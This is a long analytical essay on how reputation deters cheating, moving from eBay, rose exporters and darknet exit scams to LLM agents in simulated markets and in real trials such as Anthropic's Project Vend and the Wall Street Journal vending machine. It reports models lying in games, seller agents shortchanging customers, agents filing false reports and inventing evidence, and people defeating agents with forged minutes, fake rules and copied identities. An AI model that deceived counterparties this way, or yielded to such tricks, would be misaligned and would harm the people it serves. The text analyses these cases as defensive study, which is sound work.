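### What a good name is worth on eBay

eBay gives a better idea of what a name is worth outside the laboratory. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with John Swanson, an established dealer in vintage postcards who had an excellent record. Swanson prepared matched pairs of lots. A random device decided which lot of each pair to sell under the dealer's usual name and which to sell under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots from the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

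Randomization matters here because sellers with good ratings may also have better goods and write better listings. Resnick and colleagues list fifteen earlier studies of eBay ratings, nearly all of which compared sellers without random assignment. Most of these found that good ratings raised prices or sales, but a few found no effect.

An 8.1% discount is a fairly mild penalty for changing names. If a seller cheated a buyer out of $200 and started again under a new name, the newcomer's discount would cancel that gain only after about $2,500 in sales. A busy dealer might sell that much in a month, and the discount presumably shrinks as the seller collects ratings under the new name.

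Resnick and colleagues also compared new sellers with and without one or two negative ratings, and found no difference in what buyers would pay, so the bad ratings did little to punish these sellers. Perhaps buyers already trusted new sellers so little that a complaint didn't lower their trust further. Buyers may also not have looked closely, since eBay at the time displayed only positive ratings minus negative ones.

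Established sellers have more at stake. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed the histories of individual eBay sellers. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. If sales kept shrinking at that rate for ten weeks, they would be about a quarter of what they would have been had they kept growing.

Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and hurt sales much less. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortacsu explain this with a model in which a seller whose reputation has fallen has less to protect and makes less effort. A counterparty's first offence is therefore a good time for a deployer to tighten an agent's limits. A customer who keeps an account but loses the prospect of better terms may be more likely to cheat again.

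Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and sellers collected more negative ratings than usual just before they left. This may be another case of the last-round problem, or struggling sellers may ship late, annoy their customers and then give up. Either way, a deployer who sees complaints about a supplier rise has reason to be more careful.

The earlier version also discusses how a seller could build a good reputation at little expense by buying things, since eBay added up the ratings a person received as a buyer and as a seller. Paying promptly for a few cheap items is weak evidence that someone will ship an expensive one. Similarly, a wholesaler deciding how large a refund its agent may give a customer should look at the customer's past refund claims and give little weight to a long list of small, prepaid orders.

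### Whether victims complain honestly

These reputation effects depend on victims reporting what happened. Resnick and colleagues found that about half of eBay's buyers left ratings, and that only 1% of sellers' ratings were negative. Some of the positive ratings came from fear or courtesy, because buyers who could be rated in return had a reason to be kind or keep quiet. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2010), in *Engineering Trust*, combined eBay data with laboratory experiments and found that this reciprocity distorts ratings and reduces trust. Changing how ratings flow through the system made them more accurate and increased trade.

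Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied what happened on eBay when reports about sellers became more accurate. Buyers had better experiences, mainly because existing sellers behaved better. Bad sellers didn't leave at a higher rate. This is encouraging for a deployer with many imperfect but valuable customers, because better detection can change how they behave without driving them away.

The same distortion can arise inside a deployer's own firm. An account manager whose bonus depends on keeping a large customer has a reason not to record that customer's dubious claims. The wholesaler should therefore have suspected cheating recorded by someone who doesn't have to stay on good terms with the café.

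### Rose exporters who kept their promises

In *The Value of Relationships* (2015), Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria studied Kenyan exporters who sell roses to foreign buyers under agreements that courts can hardly enforce. An exporter can always sell the flowers at auction instead, and at some times of year the auction price rises above the price the buyer has agreed to pay. The exporters nevertheless kept supplying their regular buyers, which implies that the relationships were worth at least as much to them as the extra money they could have made at auction.

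Older relationships were more valuable, which fits the café's condition if older relationships are more likely to continue. But when violence after Kenya's election of December 2007 disrupted production and some exporters couldn't supply everyone, deliveries held up better in relationships of middling age than in the newest or oldest ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this through reputation. An exporter has little to lose in a new relationship, while a long-standing buyer already believes the exporter is reliable, so another sacrifice would add little to that belief.

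The oldest counterparty may therefore not be the one that tries hardest during a crisis. The finding concerns deliveries in an emergency, and a buyer may forgive a missed delivery more readily than a lie, so it is weak evidence about deliberate fraud by old customers. But it is another reason not to raise an agent's limits just because an account is old.

### Honest drug dealers and dishonest marketplaces

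*Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) estimates total sales of about $519 million on eight anonymous drug markets that operated at various times between 2011 and 2023. The largest, AlphaBay, had 6,101 vendors and accounted for $219 million of that estimate. These sales took place even though buyers had no court to turn to and sellers hid their legal names, which should make it especially hard to keep sellers honest.

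These markets use ratings much like eBay's. Cuevas and Christin found that vendors with better ratings lasted longer on most of the markets, and that ratings imported from other markets helped as well. A pseudonym with portable ratings can outlive the market where it began, which gives its owner more reason to protect its reputation. Buyers could learn something from ratings about a vendor's quality, but ratings were a poor guide to which vendors would disappear within the next one to three months, so they gave little warning of when a vendor might take buyers' money and leave.

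The connection between ratings and survival doesn't prove that ratings kept vendors honest. A vendor who sells poor drugs may get bad reviews, lose customers and quit without ever trying to cheat anyone. Many vendors also left too soon to build a reputation. Most vendors on Silk Road, the best-known early market, disappeared within about three months of joining, according to a 2013 study cited by Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro in *Dark Ending*.

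To protect buyers from vendors, these markets usually hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the order is complete, so the market's operator holds the money for all open orders. Wang and colleagues classified the closures of 21 major markets, nearly all between late 2019 and spring 2022. In ten cases, the operator shut the site without warning and kept the money, which users call an exit scam. Six markets closed voluntarily, and police shut down five. The operators of Empire Market, then the largest, left in 2020 with about $30 million in bitcoin.

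Some operators closed their markets without taking their users' money. White House Market announced its retirement in 2021, stopped taking orders and stayed open until vendors had completed the existing ones. The administrators of Aurora Market told an interviewer that greedy operators would run off with three to five million after about five months. About three months after the interview, Aurora's operators disappeared with their users' money.

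The café's condition explains why a marketplace can be less trustworthy than the people who trade on it. Suppose an operator earns $500,000 a month and holds $5 million of other people's money. At δ = 0.95, the future of the business is worth $9.5 million, and the operator stays. If the risk of arrest rises and δ falls to 0.9, the future is worth only $4.5 million, and stealing the deposits pays better. Police pressure may therefore bring some exit scams forward. Wang and colleagues found that markets were most likely to close when they were highly visible, under attack or growing rapidly towards their peak, which fits this account. (Their classification relies on public information, so some of the supposed thieves may in fact have been arrested.)

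A deployer that relies on escrow or deposits needs to ask the same question about whoever holds the funds. Unlike an anonymous operator, a licensed payment company could lose its licence for misconduct.

### Fraud by strangers, impostors and known customers

Fraud is more common where the seller can't see the buyer. Bolton and colleagues (2004) cite a 2002 estimate by the research firm GartnerG2 that the rate of fraud in internet transactions was 12 times the rate in shops. Payment security has changed a great deal since then, so the ratio is mostly of historical interest. It also reflects factors other than anonymity, since an online thief can use a stolen card number without having the card and can try hundreds of shops in an afternoon.

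Criminals can also exploit someone else's reputation. In a common version, a criminal takes over or imitates a supplier's email account, waits until an invoice is due and tells the customer that the supplier has changed banks. The FBI calls this business email compromise and ranks it among the costliest internet crimes reported to it. A long, honest relationship makes the fraud easier, because the customer expects the invoice and has paid many others like it.

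Police have used the same weakness against criminals. In 2017, Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, one of the eight markets that Cuevas and Christin studied, and ran it for about a month before closing it. Users kept trading because they trusted the site's name. Cuevas and Christin also describe forums where drug buyers warn each other that police may have taken over a vendor's account.

Better terms for trusted suppliers therefore require a check that the message is from the supplier. If the café's bank details change, someone at the wholesaler can call a number that was on file before the message arrived. The agent shouldn't be able to make the change itself.

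Identifying customers doesn't prevent all fraud either. A customer can order under their own name, receive the goods, and then claim that the parcel never came or tell the bank that they never authorized the payment. Merchants call this first-party fraud. The merchant knows who the customer is but often can't prove that the customer is lying.

The café's condition shows that knowing a customer's name may do little to deter fraud. Suppose a false claim for a $60 parcel succeeds 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time the merchant detects it and closes the account. The customer expects to gain $54, so the threat of losing the account deters the claim only if keeping it is worth at least $540 to the customer. Few people value an account at an ordinary online shop that highly. The merchant would do better to detect more false claims, for example by requiring a signature or a delivery photograph,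 than to collect more proof of customers' identities.

### How a fragile agent differs from a human victim

Most of these studies are about the people who might cheat. When those people deal with a firm's AI agent, they will still respond to the prospect of future business, to being identifiable and to how much they can gain, though they may feel less guilty about cheating a machine. In 1978 experiments where people played against a computer program, between 19% and 36% cooperated at first, depending on the chance of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate 49% to 62% for beginners playing the same game with human partners. The comparison is rough because the best player in the 1978 experiments won a prize, which encourages people to beat their opponent.

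The victims differ more, because a buyer in the laboratory always knew when a seller hadn't shipped, whereas a fragile agent may record a successful lie as an ordinary refund. Some of the experiments in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey made cheating harder to see. Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama gave players a report of their partner's choice that was sometimes wrong. When the reports were right 90% of the time, 78% of players cooperated in the first round. When they were right only 60% of the time, 44% did, about what the survey's estimates predict for people who will never meet again, so repeated dealing had stopped making a difference.

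Players with unreliable reports also became more patient, and often waited for two or three bad reports in a row before they punished anyone. This is sensible when mistakes are common, and a deployer may want to show honest customers the same patience, but it also lets someone cheat once or twice without being punished.

The errors in those reports were random, which makes the experiments too optimistic about agents. Suppose 2% of interactions involve an attempt at manipulation and half of the attempts work. If the agent reports every attempt it detects and none that fool it, its records are correct for 99% of interactions but include none of the successful frauds. The overall accuracy of a deployer's records is therefore a poor measure of how much fraud they miss.

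Human victims also protect themselves. In Bolton and colleagues' strangers market, a buyer could expect 18 cents from each purchase and 35 cents from not buying. Buyers learned to stay away, so they averaged about 29 cents per round. An agent told to buy, with no memory of earlier rounds, would have kept buying and averaged 18 cents if sellers had kept shipping at the same rate. Sellers would probably have shipped less once they noticed that the buyer never stopped.

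A person who has fallen for a story is also harder to fool with it again. Suppose a clerk has a 50% chance of believing a café owner's first story about a spoiled delivery, and is half as likely to believe each later story as the one before. Five claims of $200 each would bring the owner about $194 on average, compared with $500 from an agent that accepts each claim half the time. The deployer can narrow this gap by requiring stronger evidence for each new claim.

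## Experiments with AI agents in artificial markets

The café's owner might also use an AI agent to deal with the wholesaler's agent. The threat of lost business can restrain the café's agent only if it gives weight to future dealings and the wholesaler's agent stops dealing with those who cheat. Researchers have tested both conditions by having language models play economic games and trade in simulated markets.

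### Whether AI counterparties respond to the future

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, matched six models against each other in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. All had instructions to maximize their own points, and any of them could cheat or be cheated. Each match-up ran three times, and each model made more than 8,500 decisions.

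In single encounters, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, cheated almost every time. The researchers then changed the rules in several ways. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the result if everyone cheats and 100% if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| Single encounter | 7% |
| Same partner, 80% chance of another round | 59% |
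| New partner each round, with a visible record | 32% |
| The same, with the record also covering the partner's past partners | 23% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

As in the human experiments, lasting partners did better than strangers with a visible record, who did better than strangers without one. But the records helped the AI agents less than they could have, because the models did little to reward a good one. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Against a partner that had just cheated, they cheated 80% to 100% of the time. Agents in such a market punish cheating but treat newcomers better than members in good standing, which creates an incentive to whitewash, or abandon one's record and return as a newcomer.

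Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. With lasting partners, the share of the possible gain rose from 59% to 99% as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which earned the least, lost their users. Capable models, even self-interested ones, apparently act to keep a partner who will return. This should help a deployer whose counterparties use strong models and expect to come back.

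The models were much less sensitive to how long a relationship would last. In the prisoner's dilemma with a lasting partner, changing the chance of another round between 70% and 90% made no difference. With changing partners and visible records, the models cooperated more when they could expect fewer future rounds, the opposite of what theory predicts. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that older models differed from one another in how they responded. When the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini became less forgiving, while OpenAI's model became more forgiving. At 75%, Gemini always cheated.

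A deployer can't assume that an AI counterparty will behave worse in the last month of a contract, or that it won't. Leaving the end date open may help. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could talk to each other cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through all 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma when nobody told them how long the game would last.

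Repetition has a less consistent effect on whether models keep their word. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents announce what they would do and then act, over ten rounds, with 20 trials per condition. In a game where diners split the bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish, Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcement every time in the first round, 6% of the time in the second, and between 12% and 28% of the time after that. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements at least 90% of the time throughout. In a game where one player has to accept a lower payoff for the whole group's benefit, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements more often as the game went on, rising from 10% to more than 30% of the time within five rounds.

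Some broken announcements helped the other diners. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, often announced that it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. The results from groups of different models are more worrying. Some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk, and the resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A deployer that has tested its agent only against copies of itself therefore doesn't know how the agent will fare against another company's model.

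### Victims that keep coming back

A seller that cheats loses future business only if the customers it cheated go elsewhere, and AI customers may not. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market like car repair, where only the seller knows whether a customer needs the cheap fix or the expensive one. Four sellers competed for four customers over 16 rounds, and GPT-5.1 played all eight. In some markets, customers could recognize each seller from one round to the next. In others, the software shuffled the sellers' labels, so no seller could build a reputation. Each condition had 15 markets.

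Sellers instructed to maximize their own payoff planned to give nearly every customer with a serious problem the cheap fix and charge for the expensive one, whether or not customers could recognize the sellers. The four customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognize sellers and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

When sellers had no stated objective, the result reversed. Customers earned $184 with recognizable sellers and $103 with anonymous ones. Recognizable sellers planned to shortchange customers about six percentage points less often, though most still planned to do so. Reputation had more consistent benefits in the human version of this experiment.

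The customers rarely punished cheats, so p was close to zero. They looked at prices, entered the market once prices had fallen far enough, and kept going back to sellers that had cost them money. They could have detected and remembered the cheating, because every customer's prompt included a full history of its own choices and payoffs. Their failure to punish is another reason to leave punishment to separate software, which can drop bad suppliers when the agent won't.

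The sellers' instructions mattered far more than their reputations. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the combined payoff, the sellers rarely left a serious problem unsolved. A deployer can't read a counterparty's prompt, so it has to consider that the counterparty's agent may have been told to make as much money as it can.

It is harder to say how an agent with ordinary instructions would behave. The prompts asked GPT-5.1 to pretend to be a participant in an experiment, and the money was imaginary. A model may cheat freely in something that looks like a game and still treat a real customer's account with care. But GPT-5.1 also cheated when it had no stated objective, so selfish instructions can't fully explain the cheating.

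### Ratings and warranties in a simulated shop

Online shops discourage cheating with ratings and guarantees as well as the threat of lost business. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested ratings and guarantees in a ten-round market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o. As in the repair market, it was the sellers who could cheat. A seller earned $4 by making a good product and selling it honestly, or $6 by making a poor one and advertising it as good. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and could then give the seller a bad rating.

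In half of the markets, sellers could also attach a warranty, a bond set at $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8, leaving the seller with a loss of $2. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, lying under warranty earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, so honesty is more profitable once p is above one in four. The bond works in the last round as well as in the first because it doesn't depend on future business.

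With ratings alone, sellers made an average of 45.8 deceptive sales per run, or 13% of the total. That fell to 14.0, or 3%, with warranties, and both buyers and sellers earned more. Lei and colleagues then posted messages about financial trouble where sellers would see them. The table shows deceptive sales per run, averaged over five runs.

| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
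|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment is due that the seller can't afford | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warranties helped under two kinds of pressure but made little or no difference in the price war, where results varied so much from run to run that a gap of 1.8 is not meaningful. Surprisingly, sellers who received a pressure message cheated much less than sellers who received none. The pressure runs also let sellers talk to each other, which may account for this. The messages did not change what sellers actually earned or owed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a supplier's agent would start cheating if the supplier were really going broke.

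The comparison is also unfair to ratings. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so a seller with terrible ratings sold as much as one with perfect ratings. Lying was always more profitable in the ratings-only market, and a seller that cared only about profit would have lied every time, but GPT-4o lied in about one sale in eight. The fall in deception with warranties also calls for caution, because such a seller would have lied about products without a warranty, which sold just as well.

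The size of the problem under ratings alone is also uncertain. In what appears to be a separate set of runs, Lei and colleagues counted about 132 falsely advertised items per run. The sellers also used an option to wipe their ratings and start again about 11 times per run, although bad ratings had not reduced their sales. Asked a hypothetical question, all the sellers said they would sell poor products in a final round. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may behave differently.

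### What an opponent learns by playing again

The cheats in these markets made little effort to study their victims, but *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) describes an opponent that learned to exploit them. It played a fixed AI agent repeatedly, tried variations on its own approach and kept those that made the most money. Its only feedback was its own score, and any customer has the same information about their own dealings. The researchers tested six models as the victim.

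In one of the four games, two sides bargained over 100 points. Each side had costs of 30, so a deal left 40 points of profit to share, while walking away left both with zero. The table gives average profits over 20 encounters. "Hardened" agents had prompts with an added short list of rules that the model had written after reading its worst defeats.

| Agent | Opponent's profit before practice | Opponent's profit after practice | Agent's profit against the practised opponent | Hardened agent's profit |
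|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the opponent practiced, it got roughly half the profit from every model, so a deployer who tested only against that version would have thought all six agents equally sound. After it practiced, all six lost money on average, in a game where they could have walked away without losing anything. GPT-5.2's losses imply that it made a deal in about 13 of the 20 encounters and lost around 20 points on each deal, although it looks the most robust when judged only by the opponent's profits.

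The opponent mostly won with pressure and false claims about the rules, which a filter looking for prompt injection could easily let through. It rarely needed planted instructions. This is more evidence that injection scores understate what a dishonest customer can do.

Hardening made every agent profitable again at almost no cost, but the hardened agents earned only between 1.6 and 9.3 points, far short of an even split of 20. Wang and colleagues tested them mainly against the opponent that had beaten them. When they let that opponent practise again on the hardened agents, most defences held up in early tests, but some needed further rounds of repair.

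Repeated dealing gives the café's owner an account worth protecting, but it also gives the owner time to learn which claims the wholesaler's agent will accept. Suppose the agent accepts a false refund claim only 10% of the time. At p = 0.4, a claim is worth $20 to the owner and puts $72 at risk, so the owner stays honest. But suppose that ten conversations, in which the owner only haggles and asks about the rules, would turn up a story that works half the time. Using that story every month until the wholesaler notices is worth $61 more than honest dealing.

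If each exploratory conversation has a 2% chance of losing the owner the account, the ten together cost $33 on average and bring in $50, so exploring is profitable. If the chance is 5%, they cost $72 and bring in $36, and the owner is better off leaving the agent alone. The break-even point is about 3%. A deployer that looks only for false claims will miss this exploratory stage, when the customer hasn't yet taken anything. Watching for customers who keep asking the same question in different ways would work better, though some of them will just be confused.

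Practising on a throwaway account or a rented copy of the same model puts nothing at risk. The owner then risks the real account only when using the trick, and at p = 0.4 the account isn't valuable enough to deter that. Changing the agent's rules from time to time would help, because a story that worked on last month's version may fail on the current one.

### False complaints

Reputation also depends on someone reporting cheats, and those who report may cheat too. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this in three simulated settings, where agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbots or shared a fishery. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, with eight runs per condition. Half the agents were good and half bad, and in the main experiments all used Qwen3-Next-80B. Bad agents could both break the rules and accuse others of breaking them, and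 good agents were victims of both.

The researchers produced bad agents in four ways. Three used prompts, which ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to telling it outright to abuse the reporting system. For the fourth, they trained the model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent from the market. The specially trained agents filed many false reports against their competitors in the marketing and chatbot settings without being told to, and good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents mostly reported real offenders, because overfishing by others reduced their own catch. A deployer might give more weight to a complaint from someone who has lost money than to one from a competitor.

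Ye and Steinhardt got better results by giving each agent a reliability score and checking a report only when the combined scores of those making it were high enough. In the best version, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

where v is the number of the agent's reports that proved valid, f is the number that proved false, and k sets how harshly false reports count. Everyone starts at 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers the score to 0.33, a second to 0.17 and a third to 0.10. To get back to 2/3, the agent would need 6 valid reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three. If every false report counted the same as a valid one, two valid reports would make up for each false one, and an agent could keep lying indefinitely by mixing in some true reports.

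The study compared five systems in 12 combinations of setting and bad agent, measuring how well each removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The escalating version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and never scored below 1.77. A harsher system removed any agent whose report proved false. It had the highest score, up to 6.83, in five of the six combinations where the bad agents' prompts hinted at or ordered abuse of the reporting system. But it scored 0.72, worse than random, in the chatbot setting with specially trained agents. Good agents sometimes make mistaken reports, and this system removed them for it.

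These simulations leave out two of the hardest problems. A removed agent couldn't return under a new name, and the bad agents didn't try to fool the small language model that checked the reports. The reliability scores would presumably work less well against agents that did either.

### Borrowing someone else's reputation

An attacker can also use an agent that already has a good reputation. In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), testers attacked a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, sent messages and traded. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. They had weeks of shared history and could vote each other's posts up or down, and a low score limited the tools an agent could use. The platform's agents were the victims, though many also harmed others unintentionally.

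In one test, the attacker got a trusted agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 comments from the agent that had posted it. Several agents invented evidence to support the claim. One agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing on the platform connected the accusation to the attacker, who had put no reputation of their own at risk.

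The threat of lost business fell on the wrong party, as it does when a stranger hijacks a supplier's agent. The trusted agent and its owner stood to lose their reputation over something the owner had neither written nor approved. A more valuable reputation would probably only have made the agent a more attractive tool for an attacker.

In another test, three fake accounts contacted agents about an audit that didn't exist, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents checked with them and then handed over details of private conversations. In a third test, one message passed from agent to agent through a group of six and extracted private data from each. It circulated for more than 12 minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their activity limits. In Microsoft's earlier simulation, Magentic Marketplace (2025), agents shared information quickly, and failures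 spread just as fast.

Microsoft Research describes individual cases and gives no overall success rates, so the cases can't show how often such attacks would work. They also include some signs of resistance. A few agents refused to treat agreement among strangers as proof. One wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later used its language when they turned down attacks that had worked before. The defenders had also learned from repeated attacks, but they did so through the same forum that spread the false accusation. A deployer that lets its agents learn from each other's warnings therefore needs to check the warnings first.

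## Trials of AI agents with real customers and money

Simulated markets can show how agents treat each other, but nobody loses real money in them. Since early 2025, companies and researchers have tested agents with real people, mostly with real goods and money at stake. The trials differ in who dealt with the agents, what those people stood to lose by cheating, and whether anyone had invited them to try cheating.

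### An office shop whose customers all had names

In early 2025, Anthropic set up a small shop in its San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, so anyone could see who was asking for what.

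Employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but employees talked it into handing out numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to get their own quotes reduced. It also gave some things away, from a bag of chips to one of the tungsten cubes that had become an office craze. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

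The shop lost money, and persuasion was only one of the reasons. Its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and then offering them for less than it had paid. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that costs $15 online. In the deployment rule, these mistakes, which nobody had to trick it into making, reduce B, the benefit per interaction. The discounts and free goods that people talked it into count toward r × s × L instead. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the loss came from each.

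### Why being identifiable restrained nobody

Tricks were easy to notice in Anthropic's office because the conversations took place on a company chat system. But Anthropic describes no penalty for anyone, and cheating carries no risk if nobody acts on what they notice.

Expulsion from the shop would have been a weak threat anyway. One customer pointed out that Claudius was charging $3.00 for a Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that had it for free. Suppose the shop was worth $2 a month to an employee. At δ = 0.9, all future dealings with it would be worth $18, so even certain expulsion wouldn't deter an employee from trying a trick that had a 50% chance of winning more than $36.

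Employees also had reasons to trick Claudius besides free snacks. It was fun, and it helped their employer, which wanted to find the agent's weaknesses. At most firms, someone who cheated the office shop would risk a reprimand or even their job, which matters far more than access to the shop. At Anthropic, a clever trick may well have improved a person's standing. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how employees would treat an agent that their employer expected them to leave alone.

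Users at other offices tested their agents just as hard. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, probably including Anthropic's, with more than 500 users. On most days, each site saw several attempts to fool the agent or make it misbehave. With about 70 users per machine, three attempts a day would mean about 4% of users tried something on any given day. The rate per interaction would be higher unless users talked to the agent more than once a day. Although these users were known, their estimated attempt rate is closer to the 5% for the open public in the deployment rule's example than to the 0.1% for known customers.

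Andon Labs welcomes the attempts as free safety testing and accepts that they make the trials less realistic.

### Better at honest trade, still easy to trick

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on the shop's second phase. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could keep customer records, see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, and found this was among the most effective changes. The business opened machines in New York and London, and it mostly stopped having weeks with a loss.

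Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, a second agent called Seymour Cash. After that, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

The total cost can rise under these proportional changes. In an invented example, the shop first gives 100 discounts of $3, 20 refunds of $10 and 20 credits of $10 each month, for a total of $700. After the changes, it gives 20 discounts, 60 refunds and 40 credits of the same sizes, for a total of $1,060. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money despite its supervisor. The supervisor and the agent running the shop used the same model and shared many of the same blind spots.

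Discounts may also have fallen because Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals, and so tried less often while the company was improving the agent and its instructions. Boredom is a less reliable restraint than an incentive, because new customers won't yet be bored. If a deployer sees attempts decline over the first few months, its customers may also be losing interest.

Employees who moved on to other tricks still succeeded. One convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the supervisor "Big Dawg", and then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to put Seymour back in charge. The second-phase agent fits the definition of a fragile agent almost exactly, because it ran a decent shop for ordinary customers but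 gave in to people who were testing it.

Some of its customers also protected it. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. At one of Andon Labs' machines, an agent launched a "happy hour" when everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. One customer bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then used the credit to pay the $1,000. Andon Labs counts this as a loss of $49,000. But when another customer asked whether the offer was financially sustainable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the orders.

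A regular group of customers can therefore include people who will speak up for the deployer, a benefit the café's condition leaves out. Strangers who each talk to the agent in a private chat can't correct each other's lies.

### Names that anyone could copy

The agents in Andon Labs' machines could see only the display name on each customer's Slack profile. Some users noticed this and made a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's, which they used to persuade an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The sale failed only because a person still had to complete every purchase.

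The people in this office were nominally identifiable, but c, the cost of a new identity, was a minute's work. The stolen identity was also more useful than a newly invented one because the agent deferred to it. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers also fooled agents with false identities, and Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. A deployer that gives better terms to known customers, or more power to its own staff, should have ordinary software check the account number behind the name.

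### Journalists and researchers with permission to attack

When its own employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic turned to journalists. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks with the agent in the paper's newsroom, beginning in mid-November. Claudius started with $1,000, and staff talked to it on Slack under their own names.

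While only a handful of people could write to it, the original version of Claudius refused to order a PlayStation 5 or to sell cigarettes. Then the paper opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. An investigations reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. A colleague then accused it of breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. (The article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the paper later returned the PlayStation.)

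In that version, a journalist had to approve each purchase, so the journalist presumably approved the PlayStation. But the journalist was writing about the experiment and had no stake in the shop's profits. Human approval did stop the $5 MacBooks, where whoever completed the purchase presumably had a reason to care. A deployer that relies on human approval needs to consider the approver's incentives as well as the customer's.

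After a week, the newsroom received the second-phase version, with Seymour as supervisor and permission to place orders of up to $80 without approval. This version rejected requests for lower prices for a while. Then the same investigations reporter forged a document giving the business a duty to provide "fun, joy and excitement", and minutes of a fictitious meeting at which the board suspended Seymour's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes looked like fraud, and Seymour demanded confirmation from one of the people named as board members. After the two agents discussed it further, Seymour accepted the documents anyway, and everything was free again.

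Here the agents had noticed the attempt, named the person responsible and chosen a sensible check. But they had no way to penalize her for the attempt, so she could keep trying until they gave in. Even with the same model, it would have helped to have a rule that locked an account for a day after a suspected forgery, or a price list that no Slack message could change.

Only two people had to deceive Claudius for everything to become free, and their colleagues could then help themselves without lying to anyone. When one successful trick changes the terms for all customers, L grows with the number of customers, and most of those who gain have done nothing a deployer could fairly punish.

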